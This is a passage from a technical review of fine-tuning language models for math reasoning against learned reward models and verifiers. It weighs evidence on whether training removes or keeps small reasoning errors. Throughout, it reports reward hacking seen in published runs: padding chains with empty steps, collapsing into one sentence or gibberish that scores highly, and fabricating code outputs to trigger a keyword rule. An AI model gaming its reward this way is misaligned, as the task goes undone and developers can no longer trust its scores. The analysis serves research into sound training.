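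An overall J can conceal this. Suppose the same verifier accepts 90% of correct chains, 90% of chains with a minor error and 10% of chains with a gross error. If the policy starts with 30% correct chains, 50% with a minor error and 20% with a gross error, the false positive rate across all bad chains is 67%, which makes J 0.23. All of the progress would come from removing gross errors, although the theory would predict steady progress towards correct chains from that J. Once gross errors are down to 2% of chains, with the other two groups still in the same ratio to each other, the false positive rate is 87% and J is about 0.03. A developer who measures J only at the start would overestimate how much training with the verifier can improve the policy.

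J also measures the indirect pressure from an answer check. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 98% of the time and reasoning with a certain slip does so 10% of the time, J for that slip is 0.88, even though the check covers only the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) develops a similar theory, in which GRPO with answer-only rewards favours logically accurate and complete chains. The argument is strongest for habits that usually lead to a wrong answer, and J is 0 for a redundant false remark that never affects the answer.

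### Random and systematic errors

The theory behind J assumes that a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether a chain is good or bad. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such mistakes random. Systematic mistakes depend on what the chain contains, such as a keyword or an answer close to the right one, so a policy can learn to trigger them. Near-ties on minor errors are systematic because a reward model that doesn't recompute products will miss the next wrong product too.

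Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could check every answer exactly. They added faults to a perfect verifier and trained two models for 500 steps. The table shows the share of new problems each model then answered correctly on a single try.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
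| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer if the text includes "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting near-misses is the closest of these to the problem with minor errors. Both models improved a great deal and then levelled off. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every answer, so the models had little left to learn from. This supports Premises 2 and 3, but a near-miss in the final answer is different from a minor error in the steps, since a single wrong operator can put an answer far outside the 10% margin.

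The result was worse for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Its accuracy declined during training at every tolerance Egashira and colleagues tried except the smallest, 0.01%. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not make it more accurate. That explains a plateau better than a decline, and one small model is limited evidence. Still, the result suggests that a tolerant verifier may be less suitable for a more capable policy.

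The "python" rule was destructive because the models learned to write code with an invented output and give that output as the answer. But when the rule applied only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A verifier may therefore not need to catch every instance of an error to discourage it.

### Retention and exploitation

Fine-tuning can leave an error in place when flawed and correct chains of thought score the same, which is passive retention. It can also make the error more frequent when the flawed chains score higher, which is active exploitation. The higher score may come from the error itself or from something that tends to accompany it, such as brevity.

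Egashira and colleagues use a pattern's conditional advantage to predict how damaging it will be to accept that pattern. This is the average advantage that outputs with the pattern would have under a perfect verifier. Common patterns with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while common patterns with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value usually faded away. A rule that accepted any text containing "reason step by" led the model to repeat its prompt endlessly, while a rule that accepted the rarer phrase "let me verify" had little effect.

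By this measure, a reward model that checks the method and ignores the arithmetic should cause a plateau. In the running example, it accepts the 30% of chains that are correct and the 50% that have a minor error. Of the accepted chains, 37.5% are correct, compared with 30% of all chains, so the conditional advantage is positive. It would be negative if the reward model favored the errors themselves.

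Even a slight bias in which errors the reward accepts can lead a model to exploit those errors rather than just keep them. Egashira and colleagues tried accepting near-misses only above the right answer, or only below it. Each rule accepted fewer wrong answers than one that allowed near-misses on both sides, yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the reward pushed the model consistently in one direction. Similarly, a reward model that misses small errors of every kind may do less harm than one that misses only those that shorten the chain of thought.

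A rise in minor errors during training does not by itself show that the policy is exploiting the reward model. If flawed and correct chains score exactly the same and training uses a KL penalty, the share of flawed chains can rise while their ratio to correct chains stays the same, so the ratio is the better measure. Without the penalty, equal scores can change the ratio too, but the change should favour whichever chain was already more common. If errors that started out rare become more common relative to correct chains across many problems, the reward is probably favouring them. Gupta and Joshi note that no theory like Rad and colleagues' yet exists for exploitable errors under GRPO, so developers have to look for this pattern in training runs.

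## What policies did when trained against learned reward models

In theory, training against a learned reward can remove small errors, keep them or make them more common. Published training runs offer some evidence on which happens, but most include only how often the final answer was right, which doesn't distinguish small errors from larger ones.

### An early success on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues also had people read the steps. They trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K by expert iteration. In each round, the policy wrote up to 96 chains per problem, a rule selected some of them, and the policy then trained on the selected chains as examples to imitate. They compared three rules:

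- keep chains with the right final answer;
- keep the chain that an outcome reward model scores highest;
- build the chain step by step, each time keeping whichever of 96 candidate steps a process reward model scores highest.

The table shows results from two starting points. In every row, a reward model also picked the final solution from 96 attempts at test time. The brackets give the rate if both annotators had to flag a solution, then the rate if one was enough.

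| Starting policy | Selection rule in training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | Answer check | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompted with five examples | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Trained on human solutions | No further training | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Trained on human solutions | Answer check | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
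| Trained on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Trained on human solutions | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

When training started from a prompted model, replacing the answer check with a learned reward more than halved the share of right answers whose reasoning contained a wrong step. This is evidence against the simple version of the claim, that learned rewards are the reason small errors get through. Under the answer check, the policy trained on every chain that reached the right answer, including flawed ones, while the outcome reward model could favour the sounder chains.

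Only part of the benefit for final answers came from selection at test time. When the policy gave a single answer to each problem, its error rate fell from 54.3% before training to 36.4% after training with the answer check and 31.5% after training with the outcome reward model.

The improvement in the steps is less certain. Each rate comes from 200 solutions, and when only errors flagged by both annotators are counted, the two prompted policies had error rates of 2.1% and 2.6% (about four and five solutions). The whole improvement therefore comes from solutions that only one annotator flagged. Some of these may have been badly worded rather than mathematically wrong. In a published example from the policy trained with an answer check, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The chain correctly computes 6 masks a day, then states that he "goes out 6 face masks every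 day", and still reaches the right total for two days.

The policy could also call a calculator, so errors like 12 × 3 = 34 were probably rare. It had little opportunity to exploit the reward model. Training lasted at most five rounds, and in runs that began with a prompted model, each round restarted from the original model's parameters with a newly trained reward model. Later experiments with PPO and GRPO optimized the reward model's score much harder.

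### Llama 2 7B with an answer check, a learned score or both

Feng and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty, and in their runs the answer check usually led to higher accuracy than the other rewards. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Llama 2 7B answered correctly before reinforcement learning and after training with each reward.

| Dataset (test problems) | Before | Reward model | Answer check | Both |
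|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (180) | 53.3 | 68.3 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
| SVAMP (300) | 40.7 | 54.0 | 50.7 | 55.3 |
| AddSub (119) | 65.6 | 68.1 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| SingleEq (152) | 71.1 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Date Understanding (111) | 83.8 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (1,221) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| StrategyQA (687) | 60.8 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 66.1 |

Training with the learned reward improved accuracy on every dataset, so the reward carried useful information. The policy trained with it solved 14 fewer problems on MultiArith than the policy trained with the answer check, but only one fewer on SingleEq and one fewer on Date Understanding. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, it solved 10 more out of 300, which could easily be chance.

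Feng and colleagues suspected that the reward model had too little training data, which is plausible for MultiArith, with only 420 training problems. But the learned reward also trailed on CommonsenseQA, which has 9,741, although they generated fewer chains per question for that dataset. They did not sort the remaining errors by type, so the results don't show whether the incorrect chains with high scores contained small slips or more serious errors.

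Their combined reward is a fixed negative value for a chain with a wrong answer. For a chain with a right answer, it is the greater of a fixed positive value and the reward model's score. A high score can therefore no longer make up for a wrong answer, but it can still increase the reward for a right one.

Under this rule, the wrong-operand pens chain always ranks below the correct chain because it ends in 48. The chain with cancelling slips ends in 56, so its reward can't fall below the fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 1, and the reward model scores the correct chain 1.6 and the chain with cancelling slips 0.4. The combined rewards are then 1.6 and 1, so the gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.6. If the reward model scored both chains below 1, the gap would disappear. Taking the greater of the score and the fixed amount can never widen the gap between two right-answer chains, so the combined reward's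 higher accuracy isn't evidence that it handles flawed positives better.

### Rewards that add up over steps

A more damaging failure appeared when developers rewarded the policy for each step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, giving 5 points for a correct final answer and adding scores from learned reward models. The process reward model was trained on hard labels based on eight sampled continuations.

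| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Answer check alone | 30.6% |
| Answer check and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Answer check and process reward model (after one pass through the data) | 11.2% |
| The same with clipping | 30.3% |
| The same with differencing | 30.7% |
| The same with both | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, presumably because it only estimates whether the answer is right, which the answer check already determines. The process reward model made the policy much worse than before training. The policy had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. The chain's total reward was 146, far more than the 5 points for a right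 answer.

This reward hacking is cruder than exploiting a missed error, since the reward model did not have to mistake a false step for a true one. Most of the padding was harmless, and the problem was summing the step scores. Summing also weakens the penalty for a small error, even when the reward model detects it. If a wrong operand lowers one step's score from 0.95 to 0.20, the chain loses 0.75, but adding an empty step that scores 0.95 more than offsets the loss.

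Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, which they call Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and cuts off anything above zero:

reward for step k = min( rₖ − η, 0 )

An extra step can now earn at most 0. With η at 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets 0, while the step with the wrong operand, which scores 0.20, gets −0.70. However, clipping removes some small differences in score, so a flawed step at 0.92 and a sound one at 0.98 both get 0.

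The other remedy, Delta, pays for each step the difference between its score and the next one's:

reward for step k = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the reward model because the answer check already covers it. Adding up these rewards from step k onwards cancels every later score and leaves only rₖ. If the three steps of a pens chain score 0.95, 0.20 and 0.15, the rewards are 0.75, 0.20 and 0. The total from the second step onwards is 0.20, compared with 0.95 if that step had been right. Padding the chain afterwards can't change this total, so Delta keeps the penalty for a slip as well as preventing the hack. But only the answer check covers the last step, and it catches a wrong operator there only if the answer changes.

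With both remedies, the process reward model beat the answer check alone by less than one percentage point, a small gain for a reward that was supposed to give detailed guidance. But Gao and colleagues did not count step errors, so the guidance may have improved the reasoning steps more than the final answers.

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a related problem with rewarding the steps before a chain's first error. The policy learned to split its work into many short steps, so that more of the work before an error earned a reward. Withholding the reward from the last part of the correct stretch greatly reduced the number of steps.

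### Training on process scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. They used only a process reward model's scores as the reward, with no check on the final answer.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

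The collapse happens because the reward for the whole chain is its lowest step score, and a sentence without mathematics has no wrong step to lower that score. Once the policy always writes that sentence, all the chains in a group score the same, so GRPO has no signal to move the policy away from it. Taking the minimum is a sensible way to make one wrong step count when scoring a finished solution, but in training it can reward the policy for not attempting a solution.

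The Skywork run produced elaborate but faulty reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's chains for the 2025 AIME reworded, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the higher reward came from style. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) depended on wording. In their tests on ordinary solutions, rewording had barely changed the scores given by a larger Skywork model. Training may have led the policy to write the kind of text for which the reward model is far more sensitive to style.

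The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Rewording would not remove the gain from a convincing false argument either, and the policy still got almost every training problem wrong.

These runs are strong evidence that optimising a process score alone can fail completely, but weak evidence about minor errors. The policy was too weak for the problems, so most groups probably contained no correct chain. In those groups, GRPO could only reinforce some wrong chains over others, so the runs rarely tested whether the reward models scored a correct chain above one with a minor error. The same reward models might do better on easier problems, where there are correct chains to reinforce.

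Gupta and Joshi summarise other studies in which similar collapses occurred. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on a process reward model's scores fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K. In another, a language model served as judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In a third, five of ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train against.

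### Learned verifiers that compare answers

Some learned verifiers judge only whether a final answer matches the reference. Developers use them because a rule-based checker can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that common rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more as the policies improved.

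Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared three versions of the answer check. One used rules alone. The other two sent every answer that the rules rejected to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to be checked again. One of these used an ordinary reasoning model, and the other used the same model after Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned it for verification.

| Verifier | Average accuracy at best checkpoint |
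|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules and the ordinary model | 57.3% |
| Rules and the fine-tuned model | 55.6% |

After fine-tuning, the verifier recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected in a fixed test set, up from 49%. But when it was used to train a policy, the reward it gave began to rise sharply after about 450 iterations, while the policy's answers got worse, as judged by GPT-4o. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

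Huang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model wasn't exploited because the policy was too weak. That can't be the whole explanation, since a policy with the same starting point exploited the fine-tuned version. In their tests, the ordinary model also accepted answers made of empty symbols 24% of the time, not much less than the fine-tuned version's 30%. Chance may have contributed, as it evidently did in the runs where half the seeds collapsed. Another kind of learned verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out a check, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training.

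These are all gross failures. None of these verifiers is meant to assess the steps, so the chain whose errors cancel out should pass with any of them. The comparison is still relevant because the verifier that was more accurate on the fixed test led to the worse policy. A high score on a benchmark such as ProcessBench may therefore not predict how a reward model performs in training.

### Counts of errors by type

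The most direct evidence about small errors comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 9,000 problems. One was rewarded by an answer check, and the other by a learned generative verifier that scored the whole chain from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme written for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked solutions with right answers for faults, and its judgements agreed well with those of human experts. The table shows four of the six types of fault.

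| Fault in a right-answer solution | Answer check | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to the right result without a derivation | 175 | 50 |
| Skips a needed condition, such as x ≠ 0 | 232 | 113 |
| Relies on an unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Contains an error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last row is the closest match to the minor errors in flawed positives. It includes errors that cancel out and errors that don't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. These errors rose by 76% under the learned reward, while the more serious faults became less common. The policy also got better at reaching right answers by sound reasoning, so it did not collapse.

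This pattern would arise if the reward model penalised leaps but scored chains with slips nearly as high as sound chains. Training should then shift the policy from leaps towards both sound chains and chains with slips. The reward model did miss some faults, since 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed, but Mang and colleagues did not report which types of fault these solutions contained.

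They attribute the rise to longer reasoning, which gives the policy more chances to slip. Length alone could explain the rise. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip, a 10-step chain has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one and a 20-step chain has an 18.2% chance, so doubling the length nearly doubles the number of flawed chains. The policy with the learned reward also solved more problems, so Gemini had more right answers in which to find faults. Slips per step, or the ratio of flawed to sound chains, would help separate these explanations, but the published counts provide neither.

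Mang and colleagues also argue that the policy was not exploiting a preference for length, because longer responses were less often correct (a correlation of −0.24). That is not a good test, because the policy fails more often on harder problems, which also tend to need longer responses. The relevant correlation is between length and reward across responses to the same problem.

### The missing experiment

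Premise 3 is that the fine-tuned policy keeps producing flawed chains because the reward fails to separate them from correct ones. It is well established that flawed chains survive. *FAPO* reports that 20% to 40% of right-answer chains are flawed across various models, and that this share stayed at around 30% during training while accuracy steadily rose. If the reward came from the final answer alone, flawed and correct chains with the right answer would tie, and the theory predicts a constant share for a tie under a KL penalty. But *FAPO* counts leaps as well as slips, and a tie under an answer check is not evidence of a tie under a learned reward.

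For learned rewards, it is still an inference that policies make more small reasoning errors because the reward model misses them. Uesato and colleagues found that step errors fell, and the collapses in later work came from padding, style and empty answers. Mang and colleagues' counts are consistent with the reward model scoring flawed and correct reasoning almost equally, but nobody has measured the score gap for the errors that became more common.

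Several studies have carried out parts of the experiment that would settle this:

- *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* controlled the starting errors. It fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K chains with wrong operators, wrong operands, calculation slips and three other faults, then trained it with GRPO and an answer check. With every training chain corrupted, average accuracy was 13.8% before GRPO and about 60% afterwards, close to the result from clean chains.
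- Egashira and colleagues controlled the reward by making a verifier accept answers close to the right one, but they measured only the answers.
- *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) counted errors by type before and after training a 7-billion-parameter model on probability problems. Reinforcement learning with an answer check generally reduced derivation, copying and arithmetic errors more than supervised fine-tuning did.

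The corruption study also tested flawed positives. In a third of its corrupted set-ups, the chain contained an error but ended with the right answer, so the model learned to write wrong steps before a right result. Accuracy recovered there too, but the study did not count how many wrong steps remained.

A complete test could use word problems generated by a program that can also check every step. One group of policies would train on a reward that penalizes every wrong step, and another on the same reward except that it ignores wrong operands. If Premise 3 is right, arithmetic slips should become rarer in both groups, while wrong operands should persist only in the second. Adding an answer check to both rewards would show how many of those wrong operands disappear because they make the answer wrong. Repeating the test with a learned reward model, after measuring its score gap for each type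 of error, would show whether small gaps predict which errors survive.

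## Whether a larger or stronger reward model solves the problem

If training keeps the errors that a reward model misses, the obvious remedy is a reward model that misses fewer. Premise 4 is that a stronger reward model widens the score gap and so cures the problem. A developer can strengthen a reward model by giving it more parameters, training it on more or better data, or letting it spend more computation on each verdict, usually by writing out a check first. These changes have different effects on a chain of thought that contains 12 × 3 = 34.

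A small calculation shows how parameters and labels interact. Suppose a reward model trained on pairs notices the slip in a fraction c of them and scores both chains equally in the rest. Where it notices the slip, the best-fitting gap depends, as before, on how often labellers pick the flawed chain. The average score gap is c times that gap:

| | Labels wrong in 40% of pairs | Labels wrong in 2% of pairs |
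|---|---|---|
| Notices 30% of slips | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Notices every slip | 0.41 | 3.9 |

A larger network might move the reward model from the top row to the bottom one, which more than triples the gap. Better labels increase the gap almost tenfold, even with a small network. However, the 1.2 is an average of 3.9 on the slips that the small network notices and zero on the others, so training would remove some kinds of slip but not others.

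### Size in the 2022 scaling law

The best-known argument for larger reward models comes from work on general instructions rather than reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before the true reward falls. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label which response in each pair was better, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then trained a policy against each smaller model with PPO.

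The true reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gain in true reward was close to

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the results. This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs. The derivative of R is α − β − β log d, and setting it to zero puts the peak at

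d* = exp( α/β − 1 )

The true reward at the peak is β · d*. If training continues to a distance of about 2.7 · d*, the true reward falls back to its starting value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that they could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Because β is inside the exponential, a modest fall in β moves the peak considerably. For example, if α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, and the true reward there rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Training against a larger reward model can therefore continue for longer before it does harm, and produces a better policy.

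The formula also implies that size makes little difference early on. When d is 1, log d is zero, so the true reward is α whatever the size of the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute β mostly to the policy drifting towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and they connect α with noise in the learned score. A reward model that gives nearly equal scores to responses with and without small errors does so from the first batch, before the policy has drifted, so this problem seems closer to α, which did not change with size. This is only an analogy, and when they used the reward models to pick the best of n responses instead of training a policy, both coefficients changed with size.

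A more serious limitation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton name as the main one in their work, is that the labels in these experiments always agreed with the true reward. The law therefore describes the benefit of size when the labels are right, but real labellers sometimes prefer a response that only appears to be what they want. If the 6-billion-parameter model had missed the error in 12 × 3 = 34, the "true" reward would have missed it too, and none of the curves would have shown a problem.

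They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. Relying on this for small errors would be risky. In the earlier example where 5% of training pairs contained slips, learning to detect slips lowered the total loss by only 0.001, so two reward models could have almost identical losses even if only one detected slips.

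Published trends for the size of the policy are less consistent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects such trends, also cites a finding that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards. It cites another that, with methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

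### More comparisons

Training on more comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments with a reward model of 12 million parameters. Repeating the same comparisons helped very little. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

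They did not find a clean law for the amount of data, and a recent re-examination supplies one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is simplest for a policy that picks the best of N responses. The best of N normally distributed rewards is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and picking it uses about log N of KL divergence, so a policy allowed K can search roughly exp(K) responses. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about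 any others. The limit is therefore set by the smaller of exp(K) and 2pM.

The return on data is therefore very slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward each model could reach followed √(log M) closely at all three sizes, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992. It did so even when random noise had flipped a third of the labels, but for the smallest model, log M fitted about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

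The upper limit applies to reward models of any size, because the proof allows the policy to use the comparisons directly. If the comparisons were the only evidence about which responses are good, as the proof assumes, extra parameters would not help once the reward model had used all the information in them. But a pretrained language model has already learned that 12 × 3 is 36. A larger one has usually learned more mathematics, and a few labelled errors might be enough to train it to use that knowledge when scoring. This is probably the best argument for using a larger reward model to catch small errors.

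The result on noisy labels is only partly reassuring. Random label flips average out over many comparisons, but if labellers consistently overlook the same kind of reasoning error, more of their labels will only train the reward model to ignore it.

### Hard2Verify

Tests of graders on difficult proofs show how much size matters. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *Hard2Verify* by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 problems from recent olympiads. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in all. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking every step and judged 58% of them correct. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound.

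Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 verifiers. The table shows how some of them did on single steps. The last column is J, the acceptance rate for correct steps minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 97% | 48% | 0.45 |
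| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 38% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 13% | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 22% | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87% | 28% | 0.15 |

The weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. Premise 1 is close to true for a verifier like this on olympiad proofs, despite its 70 billion parameters.

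Larger models did not consistently catch more errors. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before giving a verdict, caught more than twice as many as Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times larger but doesn't reason at length first. Within the Qwen3 family, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters made no real difference, although the 235-billion-parameter version did better. Among the process reward models, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM caught slightly fewer wrong steps than the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger version had been clearly better on ProcessBench, where the problems are mostly easier and the solutions came from weaker models. Its extra parameters may have helped mainly on solutions like those in its training data.

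The strict marking could exaggerate the failures, since a verifier might find a mistake and then accept the steps that follow from it. But the pattern is similar for whole solutions, where flagging any one step is enough to reject the whole. Qwen3-8B rejected 58% of the flawed solutions, Qwen3-32B rejected 50%, and Llama-3.3-70B rejected 16%.

Many of these errors are more than small slips. In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for every input, and an open verifier accepted the step. Hard2Verify therefore measures the ability to find gaps in an argument at least as much as the ability to find small slips.

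Pandit and colleagues also found that when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded their own solutions, they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers suggest that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the policy it grades. However, this comparison sets a low bar. A verifier that accepts every step judges exactly as many steps correctly as the policy got right, so to do better it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones.

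### Longer checks and verifiers trained on proofs

More computation per verdict produced larger and more consistent gains than more parameters did. The two gpt-oss models can reason at low, medium or high effort. The table gives their scores on single steps, each the harmonic mean of the two rates in the previous table.

| Verifier | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
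| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |

At low effort, a model with six times as many parameters scored less than two points higher. Reasoning for longer added 11 to 13 points, and the small model at high effort easily beat the large one at low effort. Writing out a check lets the model work out 12 × 3 before it judges the step.

Taking a majority vote of short checks hardly helped, even with 16 checks. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because each step depends on the ones before it, so a verifier benefits more from thinking longer than from making several short attempts. The voting rule may also be part of the cause. If each short check catches a particular slip 20% of the time, a majority of 16 will catch it less than 1% of the time, but at least one will catch it 97% of the time. Rejecting a chain when any check finds a fault would work better, provided that something filters out the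 false alarms.

Shao and colleagues built a filter of this kind, which they call meta-verification, for the proof verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2. It checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real. They alternated between improving the verifier and using it to train the policy. As the policy's proofs became harder to judge, they spent more computation checking them and used the verdicts as new training labels, with no human annotators. The resulting model did very well in competition mathematics.

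This approach uses computation to produce better labels, so it addresses a weakness that size alone does not fix. Its main risk is that similar models miss the same errors. If a model always misses the same 30% of errors, repeated checks will catch at most 70%, and the rest will enter the next training set labeled correct. This overlap seems to be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such closely correlated errors that the nine together were worth about two independent votes.

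A verifier that reasons before judging is also not guaranteed to stay reliable when a policy trains against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that giving an evaluator more reasoning capacity does not necessarily make it more robust to over-optimisation.

### Stronger verifiers in training

In one comparison of two verifiers used in training, the larger one did better. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to write short Python programs. Each problem came with three unit tests, which a computer would normally run. In two of the training runs, a language model instead read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. The table shows the average reward on new problems, calculated by actually running the tests. The reward is the share of tests passed minus a small penalty for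 badly formatted answers.

| Source of the training reward | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Predictions by Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Predictions by Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |

Before training, the policy scored 0.487. Training with the larger verifier made it almost as good as training with the real tests. With the smaller verifier, it peaked early and then got worse, while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of what the smaller one accepted was wrong.

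Plesner and colleagues warn that there was only one run per verifier and that the two verifiers graded different policies, so the comparison does not show which property made the difference. It also does not isolate the effect of size. The better verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters and so more stored knowledge, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, fewer than Qwen3-4B does, so it did not use more computation per token.

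Once a verifier is fairly good, further improvements seem to bring little. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a trained verifier was far more accurate than the standard rule-based answer check, but using it as the reward raised performance by only 0.8 points. These verifiers compared final answers. A verifier that reliably caught reasoning errors could bring a larger gain, especially if researchers counted wrong steps instead of wrong answers.

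Gupta and Joshi also report that larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. In one set of experiments outside mathematics, policies exploited judges of every size that did not reason before judging. When the judges did reason, the policies learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers treated as ground truth. A stronger verifier can therefore make exploitation harder to notice without preventing it.

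### A policy that improves too

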